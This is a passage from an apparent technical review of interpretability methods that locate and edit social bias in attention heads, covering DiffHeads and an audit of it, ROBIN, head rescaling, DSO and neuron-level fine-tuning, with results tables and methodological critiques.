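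However, the plot of these results shows the absolute change, so a rise in unfairness looks the same as a fall. According to the accompanying text, masking the "bias-prone" heads raised unfairness, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. On the main set of questions, only 3.5% of Qwen's step-by-step answers were unfair. If the pilot's starting rate was close to that, a change of 60 points could only be a rise. The pilot is good evidence that these heads affect the answers, but if anything it suggests that masking them makes the answers more unfair.

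The full method scores every head in the model. For one answer, the score is

S = average over the answer's tokens of max(0, W_O z · v)²

Here z is the head's output at one token, W_O z is what the head adds to the residual stream, and v is a reference direction computed from the first few tokens of the answer. A head scores high if it pushes the residual stream toward the answer the model gives. If the dot products at three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, the negative value counts as zero and the score is (4 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 1.67.

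Han and colleagues average each head's scores separately over unfair and fair answers and standardise them within each layer, so that heads in different layers are comparable. They then mask the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. A head that contributes to every kind of answer should rank near the top for both and so not be masked.

### The reported reductions

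The main test used 2,516 questions about age, gender, race, religion and other attributes. Some were asked in a single turn and others in two, such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy?" followed by "Men or women." The table gives the percentage of unfair answers.

| Model and dialogue | Prompt | Original | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one turn | Direct | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
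| | Step by step | 22.1 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one turn | Direct | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| | Step by step | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two turns | Direct | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| | Step by step | 26.5 | 31.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two turns | Direct | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| | Step by step | 5.9 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Han and colleagues report overall reductions of 49.4% for direct prompts and 40.3% for step-by-step prompts. These figures match the drops in the average across the four direct rows (from 55.1 to 27.9) and the four step-by-step rows (from 14.5 to 8.7). Unfairness fell in all eight rows. In the one-turn test, telling the original Llama to think step by step worked better than masking its heads, with 22.1% unfair answers compared with 28.5%. Masking worked better in the two-turn test.

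Masking also made the models somewhat less capable. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge. Qwen's accuracy fell by about two points on each.

Since the judge counts a refusal as fair, a model could improve its score by refusing more often. Han and colleagues therefore also tested DiffHeads on BBQ, where they say refusing does not help. DiffHeads lowered unfairness from 13.56 to 5.45, compared with 7.23 under step-by-step prompting and 10.22 under Zayed and colleagues' single-head ranking. This is the best evidence that DiffHeads does more than encourage refusals, but it isn't conclusive. A model that had become more reluctant to choose would still do better on BBQ's ambiguous questions, and the paper gives only one unfairness score for ambiguous and unambiguous questions combined.

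### Length, prompt or bias

Alam tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both compressed to 4 bits per weight. The questions again forced a choice between two groups, and a role-play instruction, or persona, made the models more willing to choose. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, each with a direct and a step-by-step prompt, and tested the masked models on 80 other questions. Alam used rules to label each answer, based on its first 250 characters, as unfair if it committed to a group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise.

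The effect of prompting reproduced clearly. Qwen's answers were unfair 80% of the time with direct prompts and 22.5% with step-by-step prompts, while Llama's were unfair 78% and 17% of the time. The step-by-step figures are less certain because the rules could not classify a third of Qwen's step-by-step answers and 40% of Llama's.

Alam then made a "fairness map" of the model by subtracting each head's average score on fair answers from its average score on unfair ones. A second map used the same scores but compared long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. The two maps were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored higher on unfair answers tended to score lower on long ones. If the scores measured bias, the maps should not have been so closely related.

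The heads might have been tracking the length of the answer rather than bias. Unfair answers such as "Men are more trustworthy" are shorter than refusals, which usually come with reasons. In Qwen, the unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and the fair ones 105. Four further checks on the same data were consistent with this explanation.

Alam tested the idea by changing answer length directly. Alam gave the model the same questions with two additional prompts, one asking for a choice and a detailed explanation, the other for one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data lacked. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and compared their scores with length and with the fairness label. The answer counts match Qwen's, so the experiment seems to cover only that model.

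| Prompt | Classified answers | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Choice with detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Over all 220 answers, the score still had a strong negative correlation with length (−0.758). But the correlation was much weaker within three of the four prompts, and for one of them it was positive. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only about 1% of the variance in the score.

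For example, suppose one prompt produces answers of 10 and 12 words that both score 5, and another produces answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1. Across all four answers, longer ones score lower, but within each prompt length makes no difference. The correlation comes entirely from differences between the two prompts.

The prompt explained 64% of the variance, length 43% and the fairness label 27%, each on its own. Length can't account for the order of the scores. The one-sentence prompt produced the shortest answers and the step-by-step prompt the longest, but both were associated with high scores, while the detailed prompt, whose answers were of intermediate length, was associated with low ones. The experiment doesn't show which feature of a prompt matters, because the four prompts differ in wording, position of the instruction and answer format.

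With the prompt held constant, the score did follow the unfair label. This does not show that the heads carry bias, because under Alam's rules an answer is unfair only if it names a group. Among the one-sentence answers, 12 of the 13 fair ones named no group, using phrases such as "not determined by gender", so the label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 answers. A head that helps to write the word "men" would score the same as a head that carries a prejudice about men, and no further analysis of these answers can separate the two.

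The reference direction is a further difficulty, because DiffHeads computes it from the model's own answer and so measures each head against a direction that the head helped to produce. The same fair and unfair labels are also used both to choose the heads and to judge the result. Yang and colleagues had recognised this circularity in their own work and added a second measure of bias.

Alam also looked at where the high-scoring heads were. Han and colleagues hypothesized that they are in the last layer, and their pilot masked heads only there. In the audit, under Alam's preferred reading of DiffHeads, the last four layers' share of the fairness map was only 47% (Qwen) and 58% (Llama) of what would be expected by chance. Alam computed eight versions of this analysis, and none placed the heads late in the model.

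### Masking the heads again

A badly chosen score might still lead to a useful edit, so the effect of masking has to be tested separately. DiffHeads does not specify whether the reference direction should come from the final layer or the same layer as the head. Alam tried both, and in Qwen the resulting sets of ten heads had only two heads in common. The original unfairness rates were 0.762 for Qwen and 0.708 for Llama, excluding answers the rules couldn't classify.

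| Model | Reference direction | Rate after masking | Unfair to fair | Fair to unfair | Unclassifiable (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 0.775 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | Same layer | 0.873 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama | Same layer | 0.795 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | 0.582 | – | – | 25 |

Masking the first three sets did not make the models fairer, and masking the second made Qwen significantly less fair. Masking the fourth lowered unfairness by 0.127, but 31% of the answers were unclassifiable, and Alam excluded every test in which that share exceeded 20%. On an earlier set of questions, removing the persona lowered Qwen's unfairness rate from 0.967 to 0.180, a far larger change than masking produced in any of these tests.

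A test may find no effect only because it is too weak to detect one. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran into this problem with models trained on gene activity. Removing heads that supposedly carried information about gene regulation did not make the predictions worse. Alam points out that such a result needs a positive control, a case in which the same test does find an effect.

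For this purpose, Alam masked the opposite set, the heads that ranked near the top for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Eight of Qwen's refusals and 13 of Llama's became unfair answers, and no unfair answers became refusals (combined p = 0.000027). Opposite sets chosen with the other reference direction had a similar effect, though they shared only two or three heads with the first. Yang and colleagues' test of their most negatively scored heads differed because it checked the order of a single ranking. Alam's test shows that 80 questions are enough to detect a change of this size.

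Alam also made ten matched random sets for each model by replacing every selected head with a random one from the same layer. Masking the nine usable sets in Qwen gave unfairness rates from 0.641 to 1.000, and masking the eight usable sets in Llama gave rates from 0.603 to 0.886. A researcher who tried only one random set in Qwen could have seen unfairness fall by 0.12 or rise until every answer was unfair, and almost any chosen set would look successful compared with the second result.

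This wide range makes the random column in Han and colleagues' results weaker evidence, because that column isn't based on a similar range of matched sets. But their reductions of 21 and 29 points with direct one-turn prompts are about twice the largest improvement from any of Alam's usable random sets. If the reductions are real, chance alone is unlikely to explain them, although the two studies used different questions.

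The random sets also make the positive control harder to interpret. Six of the nine in Qwen reduced the number of refusals, and one turned all 19 refusals into unfair answers. Losing refusals therefore seems to be a common result of masking heads in Qwen, not something specific to the opposite set. The opposite set's overall rate lay within the random range in Qwen but outside it in Llama. Two other random sets in Qwen turned eight or nine unfair answers into fair ones without losing a refusal, a better result than any set chosen by DiffHeads achieved.

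### Broken answers that count as fair

Suppose a model gives 80 unfair and 20 fair answers to 100 questions. Masking some heads turns 24 of the unfair answers and six of the fair ones into gibberish and leaves the other 70 unchanged. Of those 70, 56 are unfair, so the unfair rate is still 56/70 = 0.80. If the gibberish answers count as fair, the rate falls to 56/100 = 0.56. Bias then appears to have dropped by 30%, although masking has only made the model worse at answering.

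Something very similar happened in one of Alam's earlier tests, where Qwen gave unfair answers to 98 of 100 questions. After Alam masked a random set of heads, 80 answers were unfair, two were fair and 18 could not be classified. The unfair rate among classified answers hardly changed, at 97.6%, but counting the unclassifiable answers as fair would have lowered it to 80%. Many answers contained errors such as "People from the the north", and these errors were three times as common among the answers that had stopped being unfair as among the rest. An earlier version of Alam's analysis mistakenly counted broken answers as improvements.

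Leaving out the broken answers only partly solves the problem. If all 30 broken answers in the example had been unfair before, 50 of the remaining 70 would be unfair and the rate would fall to 0.71, even though no answer had become fairer. This matters for the improvement of 0.127 in Llama, because Alam had already left out the 25 unclassifiable answers. The reported rate implies about 32 unfair and 23 fair answers among the other 55. Counting the 25 as fair would have lowered the rate further, from 0.58 to 0.40.

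Alam attributes the improvement to damaged text, which is plausible because this set of heads also disturbed the model's next-word predictions more than any other set. But an automatic check for repeated words, repeated lines and similar faults flagged only one of the 80 answers. The check misses smaller errors, and some of the 25 answers may have been readable text that the labelling rules couldn't handle. The result is too uncertain to count as a success for DiffHeads or a clear case of damaged text.

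The toxicity-based scores that Dasu and colleagues used also fell when masking ruined the text. DiffHeads may have a milder form of this problem, because its judge must output either "Fair" or "Unfair", according to the instructions that Han, Song and colleagues (2025) published with the first version of their paper. The judge has to give one of these labels even to an answer that trails off before choosing a group, and "Fair" seems more likely. The masked Llama solved 82% of the maths problems, so it had not broken down in general, but its answers to questions about social groups could still have been damaged.

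### How far the audit reaches

Alam's audit is small and differs from the original study in ways that could matter. Alam lists as a limitation that the audit used 60 questions and the original study used 2,516. But Han and colleagues used those 2,516 questions to evaluate their method, and selected heads using only 100 samples. Alam selected heads using 60 questions and evaluated on 80, so the two studies differ much more in the amount of evaluation data than in the amount of selection data. The fairness map was stable, with two halves of Alam's data giving nearly the same result.

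The persona may be a more important difference. With direct one-turn prompts, Qwen answered unfairly 80% of the time on the questions Alam used for selection, compared with 32% in the original study. A strong instruction to choose a group might overwhelm an effect that masking has with milder prompts. Alam needed the persona because without it Qwen gave only five unfair answers to 60 direct questions, too few for comparing heads. Compression to 4 bits could also have changed the scores, but Alam did not test this.

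The labels are another weak point. Only Alam checked them by hand, and agreed with the rules on 87% of 120 answers. The rules use only 250 characters of each answer, and agreement was 70% for longer answers. Masking roughly doubled the length of the answers, so more of them exceeded this limit. Alam estimates that correcting for this would make the masked models look slightly more biased, but the estimate relies on only 16 hand-labelled answers.

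Alam also had to fill several gaps in the DiffHeads paper. It does not specify how many top-ranked heads to compare, and its formula for choosing them omits the comparison with fair answers described in the text and a diagram. Alam compared the top 20 heads in each list, which left ten to mask. Neither version of the reference direction has been confirmed against the original code, so another reading of the method might select different heads and work better.

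Alam writes that Han and colleagues did not report validating their judge. This is true of the first version of their study but does not apply to the version published in July 2026, in which five people labelled 200 answers. Their majority label matched the judge's on 97% of direct answers and 91% of step-by-step answers. Alam also did not repeat the BBQ test, so the best evidence for DiffHeads remains unchallenged.

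As Alam says explicitly, the audit leaves open whether attention heads carry social bias. The length experiment applies only to DiffHeads. Methods that compare sentences differing in a single word avoid the problem of answers of unequal length, but they can have a similar problem. If the sentences differ only in "men" and "women", it is hard to distinguish a head that responds to the word itself from one that carries a stereotype.

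### Heads that passed three tests and failed a fourth

A better selection score would not remove every difficulty. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined the usual evidence for saying that a head has a particular role. Researchers commonly rely on three criteria:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output.
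- **Reversibility:** putting the head's original output back into the same prompt repairs the damage.

Quirke added a fourth test. If a head carries an instruction such as "add", moving its output into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards addition. The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, but not social bias.

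In one case, which concerned clock times in Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. Removing them did much less damage to other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's original output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head alone. The type of question could also be read from the outputs of the selected heads. By the three usual criteria, the most important head seemed to help select the operation.

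Quirke then took this head's output from a prompt about adding times and put it into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt by 1.21. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the answer to the first prompt rose even more, by 1.34. The head was carrying general information about the prompt it came from, which would have looked like an instruction to add without the second comparison.

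Quirke's main table includes eight heads or groups of heads that met all three criteria and seemed to act while the model was reading the prompt. All eight failed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect in the new prompt, some pushed the answer in the wrong direction, and others did no better than the controls.

The failures do not prove that the heads lack a role, because the transfer test may be too strict to detect some real mechanisms. In a similar intervention, adding a known task vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. Quirke also ran the full test for only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

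For bias, a comparable test could take a head's output from a sentence about a nurse and put it into a differently worded sentence about an engineer. If the head carries a gender association, "she" should become more likely. A control would take the output from a sentence that leads to "she" without relying on a stereotype, such as one that mentions a woman earlier. If both outputs raise the probability of "she" equally, the head may carry gender in general. Vig and colleagues' swaps between "nurse" and "man" are a partial version of this test, but they keep the rest of the sentence the same and have no such control.

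### Checks for a claim about a bias head

Researchers should first check that the edit removes the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found an existing program that zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output projection had combined the heads, which removed a mixture of many heads' contributions. In GPT-2 Small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of correct masking (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. The correct place to intervene is z, the heads' separate outputs before the projection. Researchers should also confirm that the edit stays active throughout the test. Alam had to discard two runs in which the masking had silently switched off, because the results looked just like a real finding of no effect.

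Before masking heads, researchers need to know that the score measures bias and not something that accompanies it. Comparing the score with length, prompt and wording can expose a problem, but Alam's −0.950 suggested the wrong cause until an experiment changed length directly. A safer design would keep the prompt constant and compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so that the model's wording cannot affect the score.

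The measure of bias must also be able to change in both directions. In one of Alam's tests, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers out of 100, which left almost no room for an increase. Huang found the same problem with accuracy. GPT-2 Small got 0% of a set of additions right, so no edit could lower the score. It got 99.5% right on a copying task, where an edit could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer changed in both tasks.

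The selected heads should then beat many matched random sets on questions not used to select them. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), a study of an image model, used ten such sets, as Alam did. Huang used 1,000. Masking one of the five heads selected for the copying task lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect. Huang limited the computation by masking heads one at a time and averaging their effects. This works for a claim about individual heads, but when a method masks ten together, each random set needs its own test because the heads may interact.

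A report on the masked model should include how many answers on the bias test itself were broken or unclassifiable, and how the score counts them. If masking has no effect, a positive control can show whether the test could have detected one. If bias falls, a second measure not used to choose the heads can show whether the model has become fairer or only more likely to refuse. One option is BBQ, with separate results for ambiguous and disambiguated questions.

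Finally, researchers should check what else the heads do. Huang's five heads had a clear effect on copying, but masking them also made the model worse at arithmetic. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and it became weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The equivalent check for a head that supposedly links nurses with women is whether the model still uses "she" with that head masked when the sentence says the nurse is a woman.

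## Changing part of a head's output instead of removing the head

Masking a head removes everything it contributes, and most heads seem to contribute several things. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a layer's output into many separate features. A person can recognise most of these features, such as "this text is about pets". For only 14 heads, the ten most closely linked features were all related to each other. The other 90% appear to do at least two different jobs.

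These counts depend on how people interpret the features, so the researchers checked one head by masking. Of all the heads in layer 10, the same one mattered most for two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. A head that links nurses with women could likewise help the model track whom "she" refers to. Kadem and Zheng note that each head appears to have more functions in larger models, which would make masking even cruder.

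A single function can also involve several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that about a quarter of the attention units it extracted were spread over more than one head. Correcting one head may therefore leave part of a biased association in place.

### Removing a few directions from a head

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, proposed a finer edit called ROBIN, which subtracts a few directions from a head's output and keeps the rest. It starts with 1,584 counterfactual pairs, made by swapping every "he" and "she" in sentences from WinoBias. For each sentence, Jahan takes the probability p that the model gives to the pronoun and calculates the gradient of −log p with respect to each head's attention weights. The length of this gradient, g, measures how strongly a small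 change in what the head reads would affect the pronoun's probability. Each head then gets a combined score:

F = z(average of g) + z(average of g²)

Here z rescales the averages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across all heads. The squared term favours heads that respond strongly to a few sentences. For example, a head with values of 0 and 4 has the same average as a head with values of 2 and 2, but its average square is 8 instead of 4.

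The score averages the gradients from the two sentences in a pair instead of comparing them, so a head that matters equally for predicting "he" and "she" can rank near the top. It is therefore a good way to find heads that affect pronouns, but these may not be the heads that link pronouns with occupations.

The second stage looks for the bias subspace within each selected head. For up to 400 pairs, Jahan records the head's output at the pronoun in both versions and subtracts one from the other. In these models each difference is a vector of 64 numbers. Stacking the vectors as rows gives a matrix, and singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the variation in it. ROBIN keeps the top four as the rows of a matrix V and, whenever the model runs, replaces the head output x with

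x′ = x − VᵀVx

Multiplying the head's output x by V shows how much of it lies along each direction, and multiplying those amounts by Vᵀ gives the vector to subtract.

Suppose a head's output has two numbers, (2, 1), and the bias subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The amount along this direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so ROBIN subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This removes the part of the output along the bias direction and keeps the part at right angles to it, while masking the head would remove both and leave (0, 0).

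*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies the same projection to whole embeddings, the vectors a vision-language model uses to represent an image or text. It notes that removing only a few directions may leave some of the group information, while removing more can destroy other meaning. It also adds back a neutral value along the removed directions, taken from the examples whose group is hardest to tell. This resembles mean ablation and avoids ROBIN's assumption that the neutral value is zero.

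### ROBIN's results on four small models

Jahan compared ROBIN with masking in BERT, GPT-2 and smaller versions of both. The bias measure is 100 times the average absolute difference between the two pronouns' probabilities. The table lists this gap first and perplexity second, with 20 heads edited in each case. The masking results are for masking the heads with the highest average gradient.

| Model | Original | Heads masked | ROBIN |
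|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 / 13.56 | 2.15 / 25.16 | 2.51 / 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 / 12.11 | 20.73 / 13.43 | 19.14 / 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 / 126.23 | 4.49 / 311.88 | 6.95 / 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 / 71.35 | 10.50 / 96.31 | 9.78 / 75.59 |

ROBIN reduced the gap by more than half in three models and by 36% in GPT-2. Perplexity, which Jahan calls language-modelling loss, rose by at most 7.2% and fell slightly in BERT. Masking raised perplexity by 11% in BERT, 35% in GPT-2, 86% in DistilBERT and 147% in DistilGPT-2. Masking left a smaller gap than ROBIN in the two smaller models, so ROBIN's advantage there is that it raises perplexity less. ROBIN added 7% to 11% to the running time.

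The two methods changed nearly the same heads, since any two of the rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20. The difference in perplexity therefore comes mainly from how they changed the heads. But ROBIN removes only four of 64 directions, and such a small edit should do less damage almost regardless of which directions it removes. Jahan did not test how much the choice of directions matters by comparing ROBIN with removing four random directions from the same heads.

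### What the WinoBias gap measures

Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the subspace and measure the result, and acknowledges that the edit may have specialised to these sentences. StereoSet, a partial check, gave stereotype scores slightly further from the ideal of 50 in all four models (for example, the score rose from 54.75 to 55.75 in BERT and from 60.16 to 61.68 in GPT-2). Scores for individual categories of stereotype moved in both directions. Jahan considers StereoSet too noisy to support a conclusion. That is reasonable for changes this small, but it means there is no evidence that the improvement extends beyond the WinoBias sentences.

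The gap can also shrink without any change in the model's preference. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 20%, a gap of 40 points. If an edit halves both probabilities, the gap falls to 20 points, although "he" is still three times as likely. Perplexity on ordinary text would hardly change, because few of the words are gendered pronouns. The ratio of the two probabilities, which Vig and colleagues used, doesn't have this problem.

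The gap also does not distinguish stereotypes from a general preference for one pronoun. A model that gave "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.40 for every occupation would have a gap of 20 but no association between gender and particular jobs. Unlike the original WinoBias score, Jahan's measure does not account for which sentences match a stereotype.

The bias subspace has a similar weakness because its difference vectors come from positions where one sentence contains "he" and the other "she", so they capture how the head responds to a different pronoun. Removing those directions may erase gender information that the model needs when a sentence states someone's gender explicitly. ROBIN's results show that a partial edit can preserve a model much better than masking, but not that the removed part encodes a stereotype.

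### Turning heads down

A less drastic alternative to masking is to reduce a head's influence by shrinking its weights. Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, did this with heads whose activity correlated with a "context influence" score. They used BBQ questions such as one in which the speaker is frustrated with both "my grandpa" and "my daughter", and the model must say who probably has an okay memory. They ran each question with and without its context and compared the probabilities of the three answers:

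CI = Σ P(answer with context) × log [P(answer with context) / P(answer without context)]

A high score means that the context changed the model's answer a lot, but not necessarily in a biased way. If all three answers start at a probability of 1/3 and the context raises one to 0.90 and lowers the others to 0.05 each, the score is 0.70 whether the favoured answer is "my daughter" or the correct "unknown". Hossain and colleagues searched for heads using only questions that the model had answered with bias. This avoids treating good answers as bad, but leaves no unbiased answers for comparison.

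Hossain and colleagues then correlated the score with each head's largest attention weight. The printed formula can't be quite right for a left-to-right model, because the first word can attend only to itself, which would make the largest weight 1 for every head and every question. Presumably the calculation excluded the first word. The strongest correlations were 0.72 and 0.68. They also checked for the kind of problem Alam later found in DiffHeads, and a correlation of 0.43 remained after they controlled for length and sentence complexity.

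The correction multiplies the head's query, key and value matrices by (1 − α). With α = 0.5, the queries and keys are both halved, so the attention scores fall to a quarter of their original size. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. After the correction, the scores are 0.5 and 0.25, and the weights are 0.56 and 0.44. The head therefore spreads its attention more evenly, and because the values are also halved, it adds less to the residual stream. Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned briefly on 1,000 unbiased examples. The table gives the bias score on BBQ, then accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

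| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | Rescaling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.68 |
| Aya 8B | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.78 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.34 / 0.85 | 0.28 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.87 | 0.21 / 0.89 |

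Rescaling alone lowered the BBQ score by 26% to 32%, more than fine-tuning alone, and it also lowered the scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The smallest model's eight-point gain on MMLU is harder to explain, because shrinking some weights adds no knowledge. The BBQ score is 1 minus accuracy, so if the edit made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general, their BBQ scores would fall for reasons unrelated to bias.

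Other details make the results hard to interpret. In a test of individual heads, the BBQ score of the unedited Llama 3.2 3B ranges from 0.67 to 0.74, although it should be the same whichever head is about to be changed. That range is wider than the difference between rescaling and fine-tuning in the same model. Hossain and colleagues also number the heads without naming a layer and state that they pooled behaviour across layers, although head 12 in one layer has no connection with head 12 in another. They describe the strongly correlated heads as the most reduced, but their policy gives the largest values of α to the weakly correlated heads, and under the printed formula those would be reduced most.

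### Learning a correction from the model's answers

Subtracting directions and shrinking heads both depend on a score that may measure the wrong thing. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, avoided such scores by training the correction directly on the model's choices. Their method, Direct Steering Optimization, acts outside the attention heads, on the normalisation steps that rescale vectors inside each layer. It replaces a normalised vector h with

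h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where a and b are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and λ sets the strength. An operator can change λ while the model is in use, but the method has no detector to decide which inputs need correcting.

In one task, a vision-language model sees a man and a woman with the same occupation and must choose which one is, for example, the doctor. Either answer is acceptable, but the model shouldn't systematically prefer one gender. If it picks the man 80% of the time and the woman 20%, the gap for doctors is 60 percentage points. The bias score averages the absolute gap over all occupations, so a stereotypical preference for male doctors can't cancel out an anti-stereotypical one for male nurses.

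Reinforcement learning sets a and b using 600 of these ambiguous examples. An answer gets a reward of −1 if it follows the model's current majority tendency for that occupation and +1 otherwise, which pushes the choices towards an even split. A penalty on the size of a and b drives many of their entries to zero. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, keeps the edited model close to the original.

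The comparison includes inference-time intervention (ITI), an older method that adds a precomputed steering vector to the outputs of selected heads. The table lists bias first and accuracy on a general test second, both in percent. The first five models handle images and text. The last three handle only text and were tested on identifying whom a pronoun refers to.

| Model | Original | ITI | DSO at full strength |
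|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 32.7 / 41.3 | 21.8 / 30.5 | 15.9 / 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 25.8 / 46.0 | 29.3 / 42.3 | 8.7 / 37.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.9 / 40.2 | 27.8 / 40.0 | 10.7 / 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5 / 46.7 | 25.1 / 47.8 | 15.0 / 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 30.2 / 37.0 | 31.6 / 36.9 | 23.4 / 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.4 / 64.5 | 57.7 / 57.7 | 5.9 / 62.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.5 / 72.7 | 51.0 / 72.4 | 6.6 / 71.6 |
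| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5 / 51.2 | 49.4 / 10.9 | 26.9 / 49.6 |

DSO lowered bias in every model. ITI made a large difference only in the smallest vision model, where it also reduced general accuracy by almost 11 points, and it severely degraded Llama 3.2 3B. These results give little support for steering heads with a fixed vector, though DSO had an advantage because it was trained on the same measure used to evaluate the methods.

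At full strength, the intervention reduced Qwen 2.5 VL 7B's accuracy on pictures with only one right answer from 96.5% to 80.0%. With λ = 0.2, accuracy was 95.7% and bias still fell to 15.4%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average change in a capability score is at most σ√(2D), where D is the divergence from the original model and σ describes how widely the score can vary. For accuracy, σ is at most 0.5, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to ten percentage points. The guarantee is useful only if D stays small on the questions that matter to the user, and training can limit D only on the training prompts.

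In the text-only results, both Qwen models also answer fewer unambiguous questions correctly than before. Qwen 2.5 3B's reported accuracy on these questions rises from 88.5% to 99.7%, but its rate of "don't know" answers rises from 13.6% to 45.6%. These figures can both be true only if accuracy excludes the "don't know" answers. When all the unambiguous questions are counted, its correct answers fall from about 76% to 54%. The larger Qwen's fall from about 87% to 82%, and Llama's hardly change. More "don't know" answers to ambiguous questions would also shrink the bias score, much as lower confidence shrinks ROBIN's gap.

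### Strengthening units that counteract bias

Alam found that masking heads linked to fair answers made models less fair, which suggests that strengthening such components might make models fairer. In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for components smaller than a head. They examined single columns of the query, key and value matrices, and called each column a neuron. They set each column to zero and measured how far the layer's output moved, using ten questions that the model had answered with bias and ten that it had answered fairly. They wanted columns whose effect was similar within each set but different between the two.

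The printed formula for the score instead gives its best values to columns that vary more within a set than between the sets. A missing minus sign would explain this, and the strong effects in the experiments suggest that the actual calculation was correct.

Switching off the selected columns, which make up less than 2% of the model's parameters, almost eliminated correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions. The control switched off random columns, with the same number from each layer and type of matrix.

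| Model | Original accuracy | Random columns off | Selected columns off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.9% | 63.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 59.9% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% | 68.5% | 2.7% |

The columns clearly affect these answers, but they may do more than counteract bias. The correct answer to ambiguous BBQ questions is always "unknown", so a component that helps the model answer "unknown" when it lacks enough information would produce the same result, even if it had nothing to do with social groups. Zhang and colleagues describe the wrong answers as biased, but this measure also counts answers that go against the stereotype as wrong. Performance on other tasks also fell by a third on average, so the columns matter for those tasks too.

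Zhang and colleagues conclude that the selected columns cluster in the query and value matrices. Query columns make up 46% to 50% of the selection but two thirds of the candidates, so they are under-represented. Value columns are over-represented, at 29% to 32% of the selection but one sixth of the candidates. This suggests that what a head copies matters more here than which words it attends to.

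To strengthen the columns, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on BBQ and froze everything else. Half of the training questions gave enough information to identify the right person. Without these, the models learned to refuse too often. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) had used a similar approach in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, fine-tuning only the components of GPT-2 Small that they had linked to gender bias.

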